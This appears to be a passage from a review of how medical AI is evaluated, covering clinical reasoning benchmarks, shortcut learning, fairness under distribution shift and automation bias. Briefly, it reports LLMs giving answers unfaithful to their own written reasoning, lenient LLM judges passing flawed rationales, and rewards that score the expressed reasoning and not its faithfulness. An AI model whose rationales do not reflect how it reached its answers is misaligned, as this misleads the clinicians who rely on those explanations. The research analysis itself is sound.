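### Right diagnoses after a weak start

A model can also do badly at the early steps of a case and still name the right disease at the end. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages, and the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed the previous stage. They had to select every correct option in questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous topics.

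The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. In *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, its announcement of the study, the hospital group Mass General Brigham reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time and failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. If both figures are right, each model must have reached the correct diagnosis after a failed differential in at least 70% of cases.

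The strict marking accounts for much of that 80%. Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model selected all the correct options and no others. Suppose a question lists ten possible diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A doctor might still find many of those failed lists usable. The paper is also worded more carefully than the announcement, since it describes the failure rate as "often exceeding 0.80" and doesn't call the lists inappropriate.

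The team's summary score, PrIME-LLM, treats the differential more leniently. To calculate it, the researchers plot a model's accuracy in the five types of question on a five-pointed radar chart, join the points and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, in order around the chart, the score is:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

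A model with 0.2 accuracy on differentials and perfect accuracy elsewhere would score 0.68. The best model scored 0.78, so the accuracies used to calculate the score must include partial credit. With partial credit, accuracy in the team's regression was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnosis questions. This weakness is real, but much smaller than 90% success and 80% failure would suggest.

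Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME-LLM scores show differences in reasoning that overall accuracy does not, because the models' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 while their accuracies ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of that extra spread comes from the formula, which multiplies accuracies, so models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 on everything would score 0.81 and 0.64. The models ranked almost identically on the two measures (a rank correlation of 0.98).

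The score doesn't always reward balance either, although it was meant to. A model with perfect accuracy in three areas and 0.5 in the other two has an average of 0.8. If the two weak areas are next to each other on the chart, it scores 0.65, slightly higher than a perfectly balanced model with the same average. If they are apart, it scores 0.60.

The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. Their failure rate can't show this, because an extra disease on the list counts the same as a missing one. They also switched off the optional reasoning settings, so some models might have done better in ordinary use.

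### Wrong answers when the right diagnosis came up

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, studied the opposite problem, in which a model mentions the right diagnosis and then gives a different answer. Clinicians chose 40 published cases of rare disease and prepared five versions of each. The first was the full text, the second omitted the name of the diagnosis, and the other three left out progressively more clues. The team tested GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, on all 200 versions.

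The headline result is a 68.6% "reasoning-to-output mismatch" for GPT-4o-mini, meaning that the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the written reasoning for 59 of the model's 86 wrong answers. Those 59 cases are 29.5% of all 200 answers.

| Result | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 114 | 100 |
| Wrong answer, correct diagnosis in the reasoning | 59 | 44 |
| Wrong answer, correct diagnosis not in the reasoning | 27 | 56 |
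| Total | 200 | 200 |

The middle row counts wrong answers where the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was sound. A program checked only whether the diagnosis appeared. The prompt had told the models to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones, so a model could easily name the right disease and then reject it for a bad reason.

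A model could also reject the correct diagnosis for a good reason. GPT-4o-mini gave 27 of its 86 wrong answers on the versions with the fewest clues, where the clinicians had removed or blurred the evidence for the rare disease. A careful doctor might have chosen a more common disease too. The mismatch rate is more useful as a measure of how often a reader could recover the correct diagnosis from the reasoning. A doctor who read GPT-4o-mini's reasoning would have come across the correct diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases it got wrong.

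A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns also scored each response from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.45 for diagnostic precision but 0.88 for communication. Its score for the depth of its justification never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT's justifications often scored 0.25, so its failures were easier to see.

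### Do models with better reasoning get more answers right?

In Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues' *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model's average reasoning score predicted its average accuracy to some extent. The team wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and had 32 models request information one item at a time over three rounds. In each round, the models gave a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 68.1%.

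Seventeen of the models showed their full reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 of these reasoning traces using an adapted version of R-IDEA, the ten-point form for trainees' notes. The models' average R-IDEA scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.56, which means the scores account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models. With only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.11 to 0.82.

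The paper's abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated from accuracy", which doesn't fit a correlation of 0.56. Its example of an outlier is GPT-OSS 120B, which had a good average reasoning score (8.90) but ordinary accuracy (56.4%, compared with an average of 56.3% across all 32 models).

The correlation also compares whole models, so it does not show whether a particular right answer came with good reasoning. The overall rates are more informative. Of the graded traces, 91.1% scored 6 or more, the threshold for high quality. But in the first round, only 48.7% of all the models' diagnoses were fully correct, while 34.3% were partly correct and 17.0% were wrong. If the 17 graded models were typical, and traces met the threshold at about the same rate in every round, at least 42% of their first-round traces must have met it without a fully correct diagnosis, and at least 8% must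 have met it with a wrong one.

One reason for the gap is that R-IDEA gives credit for the form of an argument, so a well-organised list of the wrong diseases can score well. The traces earned 89.0% of the available R-IDEA points for the differential diagnosis, but the models' differentials scored only 43.6% on average when compared with experts' lists. The second figure covers all 32 models and the comparison is partly subjective, but these factors probably don't explain such a large difference.

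A model can reason well from the findings it has seen and also be wrong because it never requested the decisive test. Most doctors would call that failure poor reasoning, but R-IDEA has no item for it. In the last round, the models requested only about a quarter of the available information and often did not request genetic results. The share of information that a model requested predicted its accuracy better (a correlation of 0.69) than its R-IDEA score did.

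*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), a workshop paper, instead measures the structure of the reasoning. Patel collected 750 written diagnoses from five models on 50 published cases. GPT-5.4 turned each one into a graph with findings and diagnoses as points and lines showing which findings support or count against which diagnosis. A similarity score of 1 means that two graphs are the same.

Patel compared pairs of models on the same case. The average similarity of their graphs was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong. Patel concludes that accuracy and reasoning structure are different dimensions, and that two equally accurate models may reason quite differently.

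These figures can't show whether right answers come with sound reasoning, because two models could both reason well in different ways or badly in the same way. The score also barely reflected medical content. When Patel shuffled the labels on the graphs, so that the findings and diagnoses no longer meant anything, the average similarity was still 0.466. In a breakdown of the score for comparisons between different cases, about 89% came from the general shape of the graphs and only 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. Patel acknowledges this, describing the combined score as "content-insensitive by construction". Such a score would probably show little difference between right and wrong diagnoses even if the medical reasoning behind them differed greatly.

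### A model that did well on both

The main evidence against a wide gap between answers and reasoning comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of the 89% and 34% scores for managing patients. The study compared OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, with physicians in six experiments.

In one experiment, two physicians used R-IDEA to grade responses to 20 teaching cases. They gave perfect scores to 78 of 80 responses from the model o1-preview, 28 of 80 from attending physicians, and 16 of 72 from residents, and their grades agreed closely (kappa = 0.89). On six other cases, which had never been public, o1-preview's median score for diagnostic reasoning was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their normal resources. With so few cases, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance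 (p = 0.055).

The answers were good as well. In the best-designed experiment, o1 and two attending physicians each used the written records of 76 real emergency patients to suggest diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the suggestions and could rarely tell which were the model's.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
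| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

These results make it hard to argue that accurate language models generally write poor rationales. Physicians also lose points on this rubric, so a model's imperfect score does not mean that a doctor would have done better.

These results are weaker evidence that good reasoning and right answers occur together in the same case, because the emergency experiment scored only the lists of diagnoses and the R-IDEA experiment used other patients. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, made a claim about the models' answers when he called the study "a validation of the diagnostic performance" of the models in an interview in Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026).

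o1-preview got full marks on R-IDEA 78 times out of 80, so the rubric also can't help anyone pick out the model's mistakes. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first only 52% of the time, and somewhere on its list 78.3% of the time. If its write-ups of those cases were as polished as those of the teaching cases, R-IDEA would give them much the same score whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

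The comparison with physicians also has problems. allenlimd points out that five of the six experiments, including the R-IDEA one, took their physician scores from earlier studies. R-IDEA also rewards writing everything down, and an experienced doctor may consider an alternative without recording it. The model's advantage disappeared on the measure closest to safety. When a patient first arrived, it included a median of 92% of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the figure for attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4.

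### Graders who know the right answer

Knowing the right answer can change how a grader sees the reasoning. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment that asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors' reasoning in six invented cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot in the other.

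The trainee made the same mistake in both versions, but the average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the outcome alone turned an average pass into a fail. The supervisors did not seem to notice that they were grading the outcome, since 97% of their comments were about the process. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino, 2016) found a similar effect. Physicians looking for cognitive biases in ambiguous cases reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

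Graders of language models could easily make the same mistake, which would make reasoning and accuracy look more closely linked than they are. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its rationale is sound 70% of the time in both groups, so the two are unrelated. A grader who doesn't know which answers are right would pass 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. A grader who does know might excuse a third of the flawed rationales behind right answers and fault half of the sound ones behind wrong answers. That grader would pass 64 of the 80 (80%) but only 7 of the 20 (35%).

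The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study could see the official answers and explanations. If they were lenient when GPT-4V was right, the true share of correct answers with flawed rationales is above 35.5%. But the explanations may also have helped them spot errors they would otherwise have missed, so hiding the answers would not necessarily have produced a better estimate.

Some rubrics build a link between reasoning and accuracy into their definitions. Under Jin and colleagues' guidelines, step-by-step reasoning is "incorrect" if it is severely flawed and leads to a wrong conclusion, so a grader following the wording could hardly give that mark to a right answer. In *CLExEval*, the panel's scores for justification and diagnostic precision had a correlation of 0.69, which the researchers take to confirm that good explanations and correct diagnoses are tightly linked. But some correlation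 was inevitable, because a response could get full marks for precision only if the diagnosis was both correct and "well-justified".

A different problem is that LLM judges can miss poor reasoning. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four of them the correct diagnosis and asked them to grade responses that the human panel had failed. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the responses that had failed for a wrong diagnosis, but 97.0% of those that had failed for poor differential reasoning. It could check the diagnosis against the answer it had been given, but it had no answer key for the reasoning. A judge that passes almost every rationale would hide a real link between reasoning and accuracy, because the reasoning scores would barely vary. Claude Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model, but it also passed 91.1% of the blood cancer traces it graded.

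Testers could copy the Dutch experiment to measure how knowing the answer affects physicians' scores. They would give two groups of physicians the same rationales for ambiguous cases, tell one group that the diagnosis proved right and the other that it proved wrong, and compare the scores. A simpler precaution is to have physicians grade each rationale before and after they see the official answer, and to publish both sets of scores.

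## Are models that use medically relevant cues safer than equally accurate shortcut models?

Suppose two models are equally accurate on a hospital's test set, but one relies on signs of disease and the other on a shortcut. The first is safer if it makes fewer harmful errors. The shortcut model could make more of them at the same hospital if its mistakes involve patients nobody else is worried about, or after a distribution shift if the shortcut stops working.

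### Why a shortcut can stop working

A cue is useful if it is more common among the ill than among the well. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

odds of disease after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of ill patients with the cue ÷ share of well patients with the cue)

During training, a model in effect learns this ratio from past patients, and it then applies the same ratio at every hospital that uses the model. If either share changes, the ratio is out of date.

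Signs of disease have such a ratio too. Biology keeps it fairly stable, though a sign may be less common among sick patients at a hospital that sees more early cases. A shortcut's ratio depends on things like staff routines and equipment purchases, which can change suddenly.

In an invented example, a hospital collects heart tracings from equal numbers of patients with and without a heart attack. A medical sign appears in 80% of the heart attack tracings and 20% of the others. A faint mark left by the machine that ambulance crews use appears at the same rates. One model uses the sign, another uses the mark, and a third gives them equal weight. The table shows each model's AUC as the use of the machine changes, assuming the sign and the mark are otherwise unrelated.

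| Share of tracings with the mark | Sign only | Mark only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of ill, 20% of well (training hospital) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 60% of ill, 30% of well | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 50% of ill, 50% of well | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100% of ill, 100% of well | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20% of ill, 80% of well | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A weakened shortcut can still be useful. In the second row, the model that uses both cues does slightly better than the one that uses only the sign. It does worse only when the mark loses most of its link with heart attacks.

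The AUC does not show a failure in the fourth row, where every tracing has the mark. When a patient lacks the sign, the mark cancels out that reassuring evidence, so the model that uses both cues gives a 50% chance of a heart attack when the true figure is 20%. With an alarm threshold of 40%, it would raise an alarm for everyone.

The shortcut can also do harm at the training hospital, as in the two-scanner example. The sign-only and mark-only models each miss 20 of every 100 heart attack patients there. If staff check everyone who comes by ambulance anyway, 4 patients are still overlooked with the sign-only model, but 20 are with the mark-only model, because it misses every heart attack patient who walked in.

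A shortcut is harmless only if the routines behind it stay the same, the mistakes it causes are no more dangerous than another model's, and the people using the output don't count the same cue twice. A model that forecasts demand for beds at one hospital might meet these conditions, but a diagnostic model is less likely to. Acting on a diagnostic model's output can also change the routines. For example, sending pneumonia patients with asthma home would have removed the treatment that made them look low-risk.

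### How much performance models lose elsewhere

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues tried to predict how far a model's AUC would fall at another hospital without data from that hospital. They studied 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries.

They shuffled the contents of each sample at random, so that an X-ray became a jumble of its own pixels and a discharge summary a jumble of words and letters. No expert could make a diagnosis from the result. But shuffling keeps the overall mix of dark and bright pixels, which depends partly on the scanner and its settings. The researchers then trained a new model on the shuffled data and treated any performance above chance as the product of shortcuts. Their estimate subtracts it:

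estimated external AUC = original AUC − AUC of the model trained on shuffled data + 0.5

The table shows some of their results. "Elsewhere" means another hospital or, for the CT scans, another department in the same hospital network.

| Training data | Original AUC | AUC on shuffled data | Estimated AUC elsewhere | Measured AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
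| Stanford chest X-rays, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring and related disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, predicting readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average across all the data | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

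On average, the original AUC was about 0.20 too high, which the paper calls a 20% overestimate. Since 0.5 is chance, the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The corrected estimates were 0.04 too low on average, but some errors were larger, and the estimate for heart tracings was 0.18 too low. For the Stanford X-rays, the original AUC was more accurate than the corrected estimate.

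The models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, so the cues that survive shuffling mostly stopped working there. Adding a second hospital's data to the training set didn't necessarily help. A model trained on Boston X-rays had an AUC of 0.73 at Stanford, but adding X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lowered it to 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the model trained on both may have learned to recognise each hospital and use different shortcuts for each.

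The subtraction assumes that an ordinary model uses these shortcuts as fully as a model trained on shuffled data, which is doubtful because the shuffled-data model has little else to learn from. Shuffled data can also contain some medical evidence. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that obesity, a risk factor for an enlarged heart, may affect the mix of bright and dark pixels. An AUC can also fall for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients. The study is good evidence that a high score at one hospital often drops at another, but it didn't compare equally accurate models that used different cues.

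### Models with the same score that behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that comparison. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with matching test scores can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as equivalent. Their examples include medical images and risk predictions from patient records. They consider this a separate problem from a mismatch between the training data and the setting where a hospital uses the model.

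A hospital that chooses among such models by score alone is therefore relying partly on luck. But a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the models that kept performing well used medical evidence, or that the others harmed anyone.

### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined shortcuts based on age, race and sex. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute and the training method. For each model, they measured how well a probe could recover the attribute from the embedding, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups, which they call the fairness gap.

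Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. Among models that label X-rays as healthy or not, the correlation between how strongly they encoded age and the size of the gap between age groups was 0.82. Among models that detect collapsed lungs, the corresponding correlation for sex was 0.59. Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

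Several training methods reduced the gaps at the original hospital while keeping the AUC about the same. One, adversarial training, adds a second network trained to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. But models with smaller gaps did worse on some other measures. In the models that labelled X-rays as healthy or not, the reliability of the predicted risks tended to vary more across groups.

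The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. A model's AUC at the original hospital predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but its fairness at the original hospital did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, the correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

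One model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points, or about 32 more missed cases per 1,000 ill women than per 1,000 ill men. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advised hospitals to test outside models thoroughly on their own data.

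The best evidence that cue use matters is from a team that compared ways to choose a model before using it at a new hospital. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between demographic groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training also did best of the methods the team compared.

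Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these results, the smallest about 10⁻¹¹⁷. With only 42 test settings, the p-values must mostly reflect the researchers' resampling of those settings 1,000 times, so they are a poor guide to the size of the benefit. A model may also encode an attribute without using it, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the results fairly directly support the view that a model with less shortcut information makes its errors more evenly after a shift.

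### When models that use every feature do better

If the causes of an outcome have a stable link with it, a model restricted to those causes should generalize better to new settings. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the main contrary evidence. It tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. Some were medical, including sepsis, diabetes, readmission, death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care, while others covered topics such as income and voting.

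For each task, the researchers sorted the features by whether they were clearly causes of the outcome, arguably causes or neither. They then trained models on each set and tested them in new settings. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were at least as accurate in the new settings as models restricted to causes, allowing for statistical error. In 7 tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less for models that used every feature than for models that used only clear causes. In the task of predicting death in hospital, accuracy dropped less for the models restricted to clear causes, but only because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

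The result seriously undermines the view that removing every non-causal feature will make a model safer. But it is less relevant to clinical shortcuts, because medical evidence for a disease can include its effects as well as its causes. Fever and a shadow on the lung are effects of pneumonia, so a model restricted to causes would have to ignore both. In the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. Adding effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks where they had identified any effects.

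The restriction also removed most of the features. In the task of predicting death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as clear causes, and 1,445 as arguable ones. Five features are so few that a doctor would also predict poorly from them.

The changes in setting were often unlike a move to a new hospital. For diabetes, the researchers trained models on some racial groups and tested them on others. None of the tasks used images, so the models could not rely on scanner settings or side markers. The main measure was overall accuracy, which can stay high while errors become more common in a small group.

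Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the result in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage (income, public health insurance and voting), they found that many non-causal features had almost the same link with the outcome in the old and new settings. The links for some features classed as causes changed more, perhaps because of unmeasured factors or mistakes in the classification.

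They also ran a simulation in which the outcome was:

y = ax + s(b · r) + random noise

In this equation, x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. The switch s was 1 in training. The model that used both x and r did better when s stayed at 1 in testing, but the model that used only x did better when s changed to −1, which reversed the link between r and the outcome.

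A complete reversal is an extreme test, like the last row of the heart attack table. But in Nastl and Hardt's own simulation, too, causal features had the advantage only after a strong shift. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar result in simulated lung cancer data. A model that used smoking, diet and lung volume did better on new data of the same kind, while a model that used only smoking and diet did better on data from a simulated randomised trial.

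The two sides therefore disagree less about theory than about how often large shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where causal methods might help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where patients don't get the hospital treatment that affected outcomes in the original data. The other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change of electronic records system, which affects how the data are recorded.

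### What removing a cue can cost

A cue that works as a shortcut may also carry medical information. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers try to remove all information about a patient's group from the model's embedding. If they succeed completely, the model must flag the same share of patients in each group, even if the disease is more common in one of them.

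The team uses a known result to show the minimum cost. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group with the disease, and e₀ and e₁ are the model's error rates in the two groups, then:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and a model must flag the same share of each group. Its error rates for men and women must then add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are. That could mean 10% in each group, or 20% in one and none in the other.

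Parikh and colleagues tested the effect of removing group information on two chest X-ray tasks and five tables of non-medical data, such as income and credit records. In the main comparison, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate to make the groups differ more. Removing nearly all group information lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the five tables, but by only 0.01 on the X-rays, from 0.84 to 0.83 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.85 to 0.84 for an enlarged heart.

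The drop in AUC on the X-rays was small, but for fluid in the lungs, the difference between the sexes in how far predicted risk departed from actual risk rose from 0.01 to 0.10. A doctor who used the same treatment threshold for everyone would then be more likely to undertreat or overtreat one sex.

However, the gap in error rates between the sexes narrowed from 0.10 to 0.05, so the X-ray results are less negative than those from the tables. The removal was also incomplete, since a probe could still predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98.

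The team got better results by removing group information separately among patients with and without the disease. This lets the model reflect a real difference in how common the disease is. For fluid in the lungs, the AUC was again 0.83 and the gap in error rates fell to 0.02. The predicted risks still became less reliable, but the decline was smaller. The method can erase real differences in severity, since it forces the model to represent ill patients in both groups similarly even if one group is more seriously ill.

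These findings seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that models with less demographic information tended to be fairer in other settings. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods helped because they removed only some of this information. They recommend keeping only as much as a model needs to make accurate, robust and fair predictions. This advice fits both sets of results, but developers still have to find out how much a model needs. Yang and colleagues also accept that a model should use a demographic attribute that affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

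### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also penalise a model for using particular parts of its input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed an influential version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the parts that should not matter, and training then minimises:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × sum of (sensitivity to each marked part)²

Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when that part of the input changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is zero, the model can use anything that predicts the answer, but a larger λ forces it to reduce its errors without relying on that part of the input.

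In one test of the method, the shade of a grey patch indicated the digit in each training picture but was random in the test pictures. The test measured robustness to a shift, though not in medicine. For a chest X-ray, a developer could mark the borders and side markers as areas for the model to ignore. The method is harder to use when the shortcut covers the same area as the disease, such as a scanner's effect on the brightness of the lungs, and it can't help with a cue nobody has thought to mark.

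Cajas and colleagues' audit toolkit includes six ways to reduce shortcuts, among them this kind of penalty, hiding the cue, replacing image backgrounds at random and retraining only the last layer. To check whether a method has worked, the toolkit reruns the same shortcut detectors on the new embeddings. This tests whether the cue has become harder to detect, not whether the model makes fewer harmful errors. The X-ray results of Parikh and colleagues show that a cue can become much harder to detect while the predicted risks get worse.

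Some researchers instead change the training images. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that randomly altering the images made models fairer and made it harder to detect race and other demographic attributes. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used generative models to address the shortage of training images for some groups and conditions. Their test is more relevant to safety because they measured fairness after a distribution shift as well as detecting a problem in the original data.

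### Rewarding each step of a rationale

Developers can reward a language model's written reasoning. In the simplest form of training on medical questions, a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it reasoned soundly, guessed or used a clue in the answer options. A step-level reward scores each part of the rationale. If a model reaches the right answer in five steps and one is false, it might get 4/5 of the full reward.

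Rewarding a model's reasoning steps during training should discourage false statements, but the result depends on who or what scores the steps. Training with a judge as lenient as GPT-4o-mini was in *CLExEval* would do little to improve them. A stricter judge could still reward steps that look right when the answer comes from something else, because the reward applies to the expressed reasoning and not to its faithfulness.

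A higher exam score after such training would not show that the model had become safer, since the old shortcuts would still work on the exam. Matched pairs of cases, like those in *MamaBench*, would be a better test. Testers would also need to count dangerous mistakes separately, because a model can make fewer errors overall and still miss more emergencies.

### From errors to patient outcomes

Ong Ly, D'Amour, Yang and their colleagues all compared models' outputs on existing data. They did not follow patients to see whether the cues a model used delayed anyone's treatment or caused any deaths. Yang and colleagues chose to measure error rates that seemed likely to affect patients, such as the share of ill people wrongly labelled healthy, but they warn that a fair model doesn't guarantee fair outcomes.

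A trial could randomly assign hospital departments to one of two models that are equally accurate but use different cues. Because the models would make about the same number of errors until conditions changed, the researchers would have to record which patients each model missed, how long those patients waited for treatment and what happened to them. They would also need to continue the trial through a change such as the arrival of new scanners. Even then, the difference in outcomes would depend on how often doctors noticed the model's mistakes and overruled it.

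## Does seeing a model's reasoning help clinicians catch its mistakes?

A common argument for showing a model's reasoning is that a clinician can reject a wrong answer when the reasoning behind it is bad. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and highlights the scanner's label instead of the lungs, a radiologist should know to ignore the diagnosis.

Seeing a model's reasoning can help clinicians catch its mistakes only if the explanation reflects what produced the answer, which it often doesn't. The clinician also has to notice the flaw and then overrule the model. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A fair test would therefore show clinicians the same answers with and without the explanation and report the results separately for right and wrong answers, but few experiments do all of this.

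### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias in medicine. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

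When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures shouldn't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. But they show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists, an effect that an explanation may have to overcome.

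### Showing which parts of an X-ray the model used

The experiment closest to the fair test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray.

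Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One used a shortcut, giving a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that are irrelevant to pneumonia. If explanations help clinicians catch shortcuts, this heat map should have helped them catch this one.

Heat maps explaining a model's predictions did very little to help clinicians catch its mistakes. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, their university's account of the study, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps did not help them recover. With a reasonably accurate model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them.

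Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to work out what a heat map means. If it highlights a bone, they have to infer that the model is estimating the patient's age. Heat maps also often fail to highlight the disease even when the model is right, so a clinician might dismiss an odd highlight as imprecision. The participants were not radiologists, who might have read the maps differently.

The type of explanation also matters. In 2022, Johns Hopkins researchers ran an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Half of the explanations for the advice were "local", with a box drawn around the relevant part of the X-ray. The others were "global", with a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

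| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| All | 75.7% (586 of 774) | 70.7% (679 of 961) |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was low with either type of explanation, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. A study that reported only the last row would have made boxes look safer, although they did not clearly help physicians catch errors.

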